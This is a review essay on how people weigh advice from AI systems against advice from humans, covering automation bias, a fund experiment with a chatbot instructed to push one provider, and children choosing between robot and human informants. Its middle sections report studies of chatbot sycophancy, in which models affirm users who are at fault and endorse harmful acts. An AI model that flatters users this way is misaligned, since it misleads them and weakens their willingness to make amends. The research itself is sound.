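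A human informant's responsibility for her advice is mostly a reason to prefer her as an adviser, and it bears on whether her answer is true only if it makes her more careful. Harvey and Fischer (1997) argue in *Taking advice* that people take advice partly to share responsibility for a judgement. An adviser can serve that purpose even when she is wrong, since someone who ruins a rug on a friend's advice can share the blame with her. A friend who would have to pay for the rug might look up the fibre before answering. But if she was equally answerable for her past advice, her record should already reflect that care. If that record shows she was right 70% of the time, a listener who gives her answer a higher chance of being right because she is accountable is counting the same care twice.

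Knowledge of the particular case can be a good reason to believe someone, as with the friend who has washed the same rug before. However, that knowledge has to make her more likely than the AI to be right. Participants in the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues thought another person would be better than the model at detecting exceptions and treating each student individually. But the person and the model worked from the same application data, so the person had no private knowledge to use, and the model made smaller errors.

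People can want individual treatment for its own sake. A meta-analysis described by MIT Sloan found that people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and that personalisation is unnecessary, and otherwise tend to prefer humans. The researchers attribute part of this to people's need to be recognised as unique individuals. A human adviser can meet that need even if they know nothing relevant to the question.

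A human adviser may know less about a case than an AI does if the client is ashamed to tell her about it. Vereckey's *Clients prefer AI to human advisers when the details are embarrassing* reports three experiments by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang. In one, 965 people imagined a problem such as heavy credit card debt, caused either by medical bills or by frivolous spending. Most wanted to explain it to a human unless the cause was embarrassing. In another, people wrote about an embarrassing problem of their own, and 33% of those writing to a human tried to justify their behaviour, compared with 15% of those writing to an AI. Eric So argues that advisers may be unable to solve a problem if clients are not candid about its cause.

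Sharing the consequences of a decision gives an advisor a reason to be honest, but it doesn't make the advisor more knowledgeable. A husband whose own savings are at risk has little motive to mislead his wife about them, but the risk doesn't make him better at picking funds. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which people were far more willing to accept financial advice from a romantic partner than from an AI, mainly because of their emotional connection and the feeling that the partner cared about them. Giving the AI a human-like name made people more willing to trust it. The name didn't expose the AI to any loss, so people cannot have been responding only to whether the advisor shared the risk.

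### What survives in studies from 2025 and 2026

Most of the early evidence concerns formulas and recommender systems that could not hold a conversation, and much of it measures reactions to labels or stated preferences. Later research still finds an average preference for humans, but a small one. *Not all AI is created equal*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people, finds that reactions to AI are on average 0.21 standard deviations less favourable than reactions to humans. At that size, a randomly chosen person responding to the human would be more favourable than one responding to the AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It also finds that judgements of AI's performance and competence have become less negative, with almost no aversion in the most recent years covered, and that effects were smaller in more realistic studies. *A meta-analysis of the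 effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 95 articles, still finds that customers respond less favourably to AI agents on average.

The smaller effects in realistic studies seem to conflict with Jin and colleagues' finding that people prefer humans more when they must act. Both could be true if many of the decisions in the pooled experiments were imaginary, like those about the tumour and the oil shares.

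The best recent evidence for this view comes from *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025). Customers of a large European savings bank, investing their own money, received advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker together. They followed the advice more when a banker had taken part. Yang and colleagues attribute most of this effect to the emotional appeal of having a human involved, and found that it was not because customers thought the banker improved the advice. But the banker was endorsing advice made with the AI, so the experiment does not show whom customers would have believed if the two had disagreed.

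In experiments by So, Sussman and Yang, most people also chose the human, and would pay more for one, when both advisers were described as comparably competent. This comes close to testing the same-standards view, but participants were choosing whom to consult, and they may still have believed that the human would care more. Participants shifted towards the AI when it seemed more competent.

The rule about subjective tasks looks weaker than it did in 2019. In *Me vs. the machine?*, Osborne and Bailey (2025) found a bias in favour of AI for personal advice, whereas Castelo and colleagues' account predicts the opposite.

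There is less support for the idea that people abandon a machine once they see it fail. The language model in the experiments by Jones and colleagues stayed persuasive after four errors in a row. Even so, a good record helped the AI more than it helped the human, which agrees with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people react more strongly to a machine's performance than to a person's. The results may differ because a chatbot can argue for its next answer after a mistake, whereas the admissions model could only produce another number.

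## The view that people side with the AI

On this view, people give an AI's answer more weight than a person's even when they have no good reason to think the AI's is better, and sometimes more than what they can see or work out for themselves. The woman with the rug would wash it because her assistant told her to, even though her friend objected and perhaps even though she remembered a wool jumper shrinking in the same machine. The view has become easier to defend now that people get advice from chatbots, which can explain an answer and reply to doubts.

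### From algorithms to chatbots

Four years after Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, Logg and colleagues reported algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithmic advice, in experiments such as the one with the photograph. The preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did.

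Fu and Hanaki (2024) made a similar comparison with a chatbot in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 news articles. People had written some, an early language model had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with the model's. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student, and then answered again. They gave ChatGPT's estimates an average weight of 0.592, compared with 0.326 for other students' estimates.

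ChatGPT and the student advisors were almost equally accurate. Fu and Hanaki scored each estimate as 100% minus its distance from the truth. ChatGPT scored 72.1%, the student advisors 71.9%, and the students' own first estimates about 71%. The ideal weight for an equally accurate advisor is 0.5. The students gave ChatGPT slightly more than that and each other far less, so most of the gap between the two weights came from giving other students too little. Students who received ChatGPT's advice improved from 70.3% to 73.4%, and those who received student advice improved from 71.3% to 72.7%.

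ChatGPT did less well against experts. In 2025 sessions with 133 more students, the average weight was 0.551 for linguists, 0.505 for ChatGPT and 0.322 for earlier participants. The linguists were not paid for accuracy, and their estimates were if anything less accurate than ChatGPT's. Fu and Hanaki also cite an experiment on numerical estimates in which Zheng and colleagues found no general tendency to rely more on an AI than on a peer. These results fit the same-standards view if the students thought that linguists and ChatGPT were better than other students at recognising machine-written text.

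### Choosing between two funds

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, let people talk to their adviser before making a choice that had a right answer. Investors received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods, which they could exchange for cash at the end. They decided how much to put into an index fund each period, and then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units for each purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 units and 3%. For someone paying in x units each period, the final value is proportional to:

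Provider A: 0.91 × (x − 2)

Provider B: 0.97 × (x − 6)

The index multiplies the amounts from both providers by the same growth factor, so its ups and downs cannot change which provider is better. A is better for payments up to 66 units and B for payments of 67 or more. Someone who pays in 100 units gets 89.18 times the growth factor from A and 91.18 times it from B. Choosing the worse provider is therefore a mistake, however much risk the investor likes.

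Greubel and colleagues instructed a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to promote one provider, chosen at random, but gave it no arguments to use. Human advisers also had to promote a randomly assigned provider, and earned £2.50 if the investor chose it. Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The table gives the percentage who did so after advice.

| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
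|---|---|---|
| Chatbot presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29 when it promoted the worse one. Lay advisers had significantly less influence than the bank's chatbot, whichever fund they promoted. The professionals' influence was closer to the chatbot's, and when they promoted the worse fund it was not significantly different from the chatbots'. Only 200 investors spoke to a professional, so that comparison is less certain.

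Disclosing a financial interest did not reduce the chatbot's influence. Investors using the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, who represented the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice. But they did not know which choice would trigger it, so they had a reason to be cautious but could not tell which way to adjust. Greubel and colleagues mention related work by Salvi and colleagues, in which explicitly disclosing sponsorship did not significantly reduce a chatbot's success at selling sponsored products.

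Investors may have followed the chatbot because it argued better. They sent it about as many messages as they sent human advisers, and both kinds of adviser talked mainly about fees. When GPT-5 mini rated the transcripts for persuasiveness on a nine-point scale, without being told which advisers were human, the AI averaged 6.22 and the humans 4.73. Accounting for this rating cut the difference in success between AI and human advisers from 12.2 points to 2.2, although 6.3 points remained in an analysis that also accounted for writing style. The same model had given the advice, and it may give higher ratings to writing like its own. The lay advisers also had to explain a calculation that many of them probably could not do. The experiment shows that a chatbot can persuade people more effectively than a paid human can, but not whether people would prefer an AI that argued no better than the human.

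### Moral advice and donations

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the promised $200 or to a stranger online for $300. ChatGPT wrote the advice, but half of the participants read that the same advice came from a philosopher named Frederick Shields. Advice in favour of self-interest produced more selfish judgements than advice in favour of others, and the label made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI.

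This result suggests that a low opinion of AI does little to protect people against its advice, but it doesn't support the idea that people favour an AI as such. In a further experiment, 490 people judged a dilemma, chatted with an AI called AdviceAI, and judged the dilemma again after reading its advice. For half of them, Landes and colleagues had instructed the AI to be useless in the chat. It told someone with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance and to keep at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated this version much lower, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their judgments about as much as the good version's did. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, however, took account of a model's record as long as someone told them the right answers.

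In the last experiment, with 663 people, a recommendation followed by sensible reasons was no more persuasive than one followed by a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about seven points away from the advice on a 100-point scale. Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept a recommendation if it seems good enough. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fund chatbot's better arguments persuaded people. Perhaps reasons matter more for a confusing fee calculation than for a dilemma about a broken promise, where most people can think of the arguments on both sides themselves.

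The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is harder to reconcile with this view, because participants' much higher ratings of the AI did not carry over into their donations. Donations did not differ significantly between people advised by the AI and people advised by a human, even after accounting for the preference they had stated before the conversation. The results were similar among people who believed that their human advisor really was human.

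Part of the explanation may be that the AI did not press users to change their minds. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the £97, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the sums it suggested averaged £36.70, close to those from human advisors. Maier and colleagues think the model had adapted to the user's perspective. An AI that suggests roughly what its user already wanted can do little to change the decision, however highly the user rates it. The fund chatbot, by contrast, was instructed to promote one side and changed many decisions.

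### The AI against one's own evidence

Before chatbots, psychologists studied people who trusted a machine over their own observations. In 1996 Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote about *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking and thinking. It leads to errors of omission, such as when a pilot misses a fault because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as when she shuts down an engine because the system recommended it, even though her other instruments show that the engine is working normally.

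*Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses a broader term, *cognitive surrender*, for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave distinguishes this from ordinary tool use. A person with a calculator hands over some arithmetic but keeps control of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI makes the decision and the person mistakes it for her own.

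Shaw and Nave gave 359 people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About two thirds of the participants could consult ChatGPT, which gave the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. These participants consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

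The second figure doesn't measure how many people gave up a correct answer, because nobody recorded an answer before asking the AI and many participants would have made the tempting mistake anyway. A better estimate comes from comparing groups. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people who had it available solved 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. The wrong advice therefore led them to miss nearly a third of the puzzles they would otherwise have solved, even though they looked at it only about half the time. Participants with the AI were also more confident (77% against 65%).

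A similar comparison in the fund experiment shows a bigger drop in correct choices. Among investors whose payments made Provider B the better choice, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Provider A. So about 40 in 100 of these investors seem to have abandoned a correct choice they would have made alone, compared with about 17 in 100 when a lay adviser promoted Provider A. However, they may have had little evidence of their own for choosing B. It had the lower percentage fee, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that some investors may simply have used that as a rule of thumb.

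People are less likely to side with the AI when they are confident in their own answer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who received no feedback changed their answers after a model contradicted them in 89% of cases if they had started with low confidence and 44% if they had started with high confidence. Among confident students who had learned that the model was wrong every time, the figure fell to 21%. These figures include students who gave up wrong answers as well as right ones.

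*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports the lowest figure. AI advice misled its question-answering teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had first been right, although this rose above 10% when two AIs agreed on a wrong answer. Teams missed 3.9% of their chances to be helped, so they erred more often by ignoring the AI than by believing it. The 1.7% probably understates how often teams gave up a right answer when the AI disagreed, because it presumably also counts many questions on which the AI was right too.

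AI advice can also lead people to accept a wrong answer when they would otherwise have rightly said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions and a model so that the AI's advice would nearly always be wrong. In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% with it. In another, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. The effect was about as strong when the advice appeared automatically. Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and fining them 10 cents for each wrong one made them more accurate, but they still rarely said they didn't know.

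### When it is reasonable to defer

Several of these experiments deliberately made the AI wrong far more often than a good model would be. That is a sensible way to test whether people notice errors, but a poor guide to how much deferring to AI harms them in daily life. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender can be reasonable when the system is statistically better than the person. Even in their first experiment, where the AI was wrong about half the time, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, compared with 46% for people without it.

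Their data also allow a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be before checking its answers does more harm than good. In a later experiment, they paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the AI, they followed 92.2% of its right answers and rejected 42.3% of its wrong ones. Suppose they kept those rates with any AI and found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong one. With an AI that was right half the time, they would get 67% of the answers right, against 50% if they always followed it. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would get about 90% right, against 95% if they always followed it. The two strategies are equally good when the AI is right about 84% of the time. People would probably reject fewer answers from an AI that was seldom wrong, but they would also sometimes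 replace a wrong answer with another wrong one.

Current models are above that line on some questions and below it on others. When Greubel and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini neutrally, it picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests, compared with 64% for unaided investors. Relying on a neutral chatbot would have been sensible for an investor. On the film questions, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often succeeded where the weaker model in the experiments had failed, but all three got the hardest question wrong. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI was right on only 60% of questions from a law school admission test. With the most helpful kind of explanation, people agreed with 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. They did better overall than the AI alone, so checking its answers was worthwhile.

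People deciding whether to defer to an AI need to know who controls it as well as how often it is right, because high accuracy in neutral tests doesn't make its advice reliable if someone has told it what to recommend. Investors who trusted the fund chatbot were right about its ability, but they did not know it had instructions to promote one provider.

Accuracy may be the wrong test for moral questions. Some philosophers would welcome deference to an adviser with better moral judgement, because it would lead to better actions. Others object that someone who adopts a moral view only because an adviser, human or AI, holds it does not come to understand why it is right. Landes and colleagues share this worry, and would rather people changed their minds by weighing an AI's reasons for themselves. The woman with the rug can reasonably defer about the washing temperature without understanding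 wool, but she has more reason to think the answer through if she has ruined a friend's rug and asks the assistant whether to admit it.

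## The view that people side with whoever agrees with them

Psychologists have long known that listeners favour advice that fits their own opinion. If this tendency is strong enough, whether an informant agrees with the listener matters much more than whether it is a human or an AI. The woman with the rug, for example, probably had a hunch before she asked anyone. If she hoped to avoid paying a dry cleaner, her assistant gave the answer she wanted and her friend did not. Someone who saw her load the washing machine might conclude that she trusts AI more than people, even if she would have sided with the friend had the two swapped answers.

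### Advice close to one's own opinion

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, use the term *egocentric discounting* for giving other people's opinions too little weight, a habit familiar from judge-advisor experiments. *Seeking advice* describes it as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice. One explanation is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind anyone else's. According to Yaniv (2012), the habit reduces accuracy more when more advice is available, because people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two or eight.

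In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) cite earlier evidence that people also discount advice more when it is further from their own opinion. This can look like a preference for AI or for humans when there is none. Suppose a listener gives a weight of 0.4 to advice within 20 kilometres of her own estimate and 0.2 to anything further away, whoever it comes from. She guesses that a town is 100 kilometres away, a chatbot says 110 and a friend says 160. She gives the chatbot twice as much weight as the friend. A researcher who ignored how far each answer was from hers would report algorithm appreciation, or algorithm aversion if the chatbot and the friend had swapped answers.

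The problem is just as bad with yes-or-no questions, because exactly one of two disagreeing informants shares the listener's first answer. A listener who always sides with that informant will side with the AI exactly as often as it agrees with her. If the AI shared participants' first answers in 70% of an experiment's disagreements, such participants would side with it 70% of the time even if they had no preference between an AI and a human. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by giving identical advice under different labels, or by recording each participant's first answer and choosing at random which informant agrees with it.

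### An assistant that has heard one side of a quarrel

Outside the laboratory, agreement is not assigned at random, and chatbots are prone to *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. This matters most in quarrels, where the assistant usually has only the user's account. If a friend who knows both people objects, the user has to weigh that objection against the assistant's earlier assurance that she did nothing wrong.

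The main evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies *social sycophancy*, which includes affirming a user's actions and self-image as well as agreeing with her claims. For example, if a user says she thinks she did something wrong and the model replies that she did what was right for her, the reply contradicts her statement but still flatters her.

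Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. They write this gap as "48%", which could be misread as a relative increase, but their chart shows differences from the human rate. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

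Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters at fault, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder gives the example of someone who hung their rubbish on a tree because a park had no bins. The most popular human answer was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the poster's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

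The human rate of affirmation on these posts was 0% because Cheng and colleagues had selected only posts that the community condemned. The people giving the verdicts were also strangers with no friendship to protect, and a friend might well have been kinder. The comparison therefore shows that chatbots flatter more than a forum does, but not whether they flatter more than friends do.

### Feeling right and making up

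Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people on the effects of this affirmation. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it in a live chat with a model that gave one of these two kinds of reply. The sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did.

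After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, 25% higher than the other group. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where ratings of being in the right were 43% to 62% higher and willingness to take those steps was 21% to 28% lower. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one. Flattering replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain the difference.

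Participants rated the flattering model's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Many called it objective, fair or honest when it had only repeated their own view. Recognising flattery may not reduce people's trust much, since Maier and colleagues found that people rated AI advisers as both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones.

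In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told half of the 801 participants that the reply came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person, although an AI had written all of the replies. The label had no significant effect on how right participants felt they were in the quarrel or how willing they were to make amends, while the flattering reply had a large effect on both. Participants did notice the label, since they trusted the supposed human more and rated the same reply as better when they thought a person had written it.

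Warnings also change people's opinions of the AI without reliably changing their judgements. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict, and some of them saw a banner. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI made no detectable difference, though most participants presumably knew that already. A banner saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong made them trust it slightly less, but did not reliably make them feel less right or more willing to repair the relationship.

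These experiments strongly suggest that agreement matters more than the label. But because participants received either validation or criticism, the experiments can't show how much validation raised their conviction and how much criticism lowered it. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

### Newer models and consumer apps

Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested are now old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both through the programming interfaces that researchers normally use and through the apps and websites that the public uses. They gave each model 1,000 conflicts, told once by the person the forum had cleared and once by the person at fault. They counted a model as sycophantic if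 it told both people that they were not in the wrong.

DeepSeek did so for 82% of the conflicts through its programming interface and 43% through its consumer website. The other three models did so more often on their consumer sites, ChatGPT by 24 points. Nearly all earlier studies used programming interfaces, so they may have underestimated the flattery that most users receive. The test also shows that when both sides of a quarrel consult the same assistant, each may come away with its support.

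Developers' own measures are harder to compare with these. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on the company's 1-to-10 sycophancy scale, compared with 1.77 for the earlier Opus 5. But that scale measures unprompted excessive praise, agreement and contrition. A model could score well on it and still side with the user in a dispute because it has only the user's account.

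### An agreeable AI against real friends

People can only be influenced by a friend's objection if they still talk to friends about their problems. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied how a sycophantic AI changes people's view of doing so. At the outset, people valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI, and valued practical information equally from both. But when other participants discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic AI, they rated it higher than a neutral AI for understanding and validation, though not for information.

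In another experiment, 592 people named a confidant they would normally ask about a problem, then discussed the problem with one of the two AIs. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make the confidant understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations), and somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a partner.

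Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which most of them had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI. By the end, the sycophantic AI's users were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They also felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap was 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 among users of the neutral AI. They were slightly less satisfied with their social life (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

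*Tailored to you* (2026) reports an even stronger preference for a chatbot after participants had spent a week asking it for advice. They were more comfortable asking the chatbot than asking acquaintances, friends or experts, and the difference between the chatbot and friends was 0.62 standard deviations.

Preferring to talk to an AI doesn't necessarily mean believing it over a friend. When 500 people in a further study by Ibrahim and colleagues tried all three kinds of AI, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other AIs to say their choice gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging AI were more likely to praise its objectivity. No friend contradicted the AI in these studies, so the results suggest that people may ask for their friends' opinions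 less often or less willingly, but not that they would reject those opinions once they heard them.

### When people move away from their first view

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that talking to a sycophantic chatbot moved people away from the choice they were leaning toward. If people simply sided with whoever agreed with them, the conversation should have left them where they started or pushed them further in the same direction. The researchers gave 1,510 people a series of decisions, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill, and asked which way they were leaning. Participants then either decided at once or discussed the decision with a chatbot first.

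The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. The convergence was larger when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments and stated more facts. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the convergence shrank, but the chatbot still did not drive people apart. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable.

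Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and adjust for it, so they can still learn from a biased adviser. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that AI advice would drive people apart. Their experiment includes a comparison with unaided decisions, which Cheng and colleagues' experiments lack. Ibrahim and colleagues also compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one in discussions of conflicts, and found that a single conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

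The subject of the disagreement may matter too. A chatbot with information about the tax rules can supply facts the user lacks, but it has no independent information about what happened in a quarrel. People also have more to lose by admitting they treated someone badly than by changing a tax estimate. These differences would explain why flattery seems weaker in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, although nobody has compared the two kinds of question directly.

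### Agreeing with the decision or with the reasons

An adviser can support the decision a person prefers but give reasons she dislikes, or appeal to her values but argue for the other option. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated agreement with a person's decision from agreement with her values. In their study, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each involving a conflict between two values. For each dilemma, three AI advisers replied, and participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

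One dilemma was whether to go to the birthday party of a friend, Maya, or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Park and colleagues assumed that a participant who had scored higher on caring for others than on achievement would prefer to go to the party. The table shows the three replies this participant would see, and how often participants chose each kind of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

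| Adviser agrees with | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasoning | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care about Maya | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Going shows competence and helps your reputation | 29% |
| Reasoning only | Stay at home | Caring for Maya also means not overextending yourself | 40% |

The most popular adviser used the participant's own values to argue for the other option. Park and colleagues suggest that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and may welcome a challenge based on what they care about. If so, a friend who objects might do better to say "you care about being fair to her" than to appeal to a principle the listener does not share.

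But this result is weaker evidence against the view than it first appears. Two of the three advisers recommended the decision that the participant's values favoured, so people who wanted to hear that recommendation could split between them. Those two received 60% of the choices in total, and the lone dissenter received 40%. People choosing at random would pick the dissenter half the time if they first chose a recommendation and then an adviser who made it, but a third of the time if they chose directly among the three advisers. The observed 40% lies between these rates, so it could reflect a preference for disagreement or against it, depending on how people chose. A fourth adviser who disagreed on both counts would have balanced the design, with two advisers recommending each decision.

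Park and colleagues also inferred participants' preferred decisions from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do. A person who values friendship might still have planned to skip the party, in which case the "disagreeing" adviser agreed with her. The preference for that adviser faded when participants chose whom to use for new tasks, such as handling a conflict or screening job candidates, without seeing what the advisers would say.

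### When agreement is a sign of accuracy

Trusting people who agree with you can be a sensible way to find good informants if you are usually right yourself. Pescetelli and Yeung give a formula for questions with two possible answers. If the listener is right with probability *a*, the adviser is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability:

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

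The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both are wrong. The next table compares how often a listener would agree with a mediocre adviser and with an excellent one.

| Listener right | Agrees with an adviser who is right 60% of the time | Agrees with an adviser who is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 48% | 42% |

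A listener who is right 70% of the time can find the better adviser just by counting how often each one agrees with her. If she is only guessing, the count doesn't help her, and if she is wrong more often than right, she will favour the worse adviser.

People seem to learn from agreement. Pescetelli and Yeung had 46 volunteers judge which of two briefly displayed boxes contained more dots, then hear an adviser's opinion. Half of the volunteers never found out whether they were right, but they still learned to value the more accurate advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung think that people use their own confidence in place of feedback, and so lose more trust in an adviser who contradicts an answer they are sure of than in one who contradicts an answer they doubt.

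Judging an adviser by counting agreements fails when the adviser makes the same mistakes as the listener. An assistant that always repeated the opinion of a listener who is right 70% of the time would also be right 70% of the time. By counting agreements, she would rank it above an independent adviser who is right 90% of the time but agrees with her on only 66% of questions. Even an assistant with no tendency to flatter can end up repeating the user's opinion about a quarrel if it knows only what the user has told it.

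The same reasoning shows when a listener should let her own opinion decide between an AI and a friend. Suppose, as before, that the AI is right on 80% of such questions and the friend on 70%, so the AI is right in 63% of their disagreements. If all three err independently and the listener's first answer matches the friend's, she should side with the friend only if she is right on more than 63% of such questions. Someone who has washed many wool rugs may well be that accurate about washing them. Someone judging her own part in a quarrel has less reason to think she is that accurate, because her interest in being right affects both her memory of events and what she tells the assistant.

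An objection from a source that usually approves deserves more attention than its approval. Suppose half of the people who ask an assistant about a conflict are in the wrong. The assistant affirms 51% of them, the rate Cheng and colleagues found for posters at fault, and we assume a plausible 90% for people in the right. Its approval then raises a user's chance of being in the right from 50% to 64%, while its objection lowers that chance to 17%. The same reasoning applies to an objection from a friend who nearly always takes the user's side.

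## Does a record of accuracy outweigh being human? Evidence from children

The first two views are that people hold humans and machines to the same standard and that they side with the human. Experiments with children test these views most directly, because the conflicting-informants task can present a robot and a person with different records of accuracy. If children apply one standard, they should believe whichever informant has been more accurate, and prefer it as strongly when it is the robot as when it is the person. If they favour humans, they should forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a robot's, or believe the person despite a worse record.

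### A robot and a person who disagree

In *People Do Not Always Know Best*, Baumann, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested Canadian children aged three and five with a person and Nao, a humanoid robot about 58 centimetres tall. Nao named familiar objects correctly while the person named them wrongly. The two then gave different names for objects the children did not know. Five-year-olds learned more names from the robot than from the person, while three-year-olds accepted names from both about equally often.

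Nao's human shape does not explain the five-year-olds' choice. They correctly said Nao had mechanical insides, and a new group of five-year-olds also preferred the names given by Cozmo, a robot that does not look like a person. A new group of three-year-olds again split their answers evenly.

An even split could mean that three-year-olds did not notice who had been right, or that they noticed but leaned towards the human enough to cancel out the robot's better record. The second explanation fits better with *Do preschoolers trust a competent robot pointer?*, in which a robot pointed at a toy in a transparent box while a person pointed at an empty one. Both then pointed at boxes the children could not see into. Three-year-olds preferred to ask the robot for help and correctly said it had been the accurate one. Yet when the two pointed at different boxes, the children endorsed each one's choice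 equally often.

*Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, a conference poster (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, May 2026), reports the same pattern with informants that did not speak. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human. Five-year-olds sided with the robot even though it showed few signs of having a mind of its own. All three researchers also worked on the 2023 experiments, so the agreement between the two studies is not fully independent. The robot was always the accurate informant in the 2023 experiments, so those results can't show whether children would have backed an accurate human more firmly.

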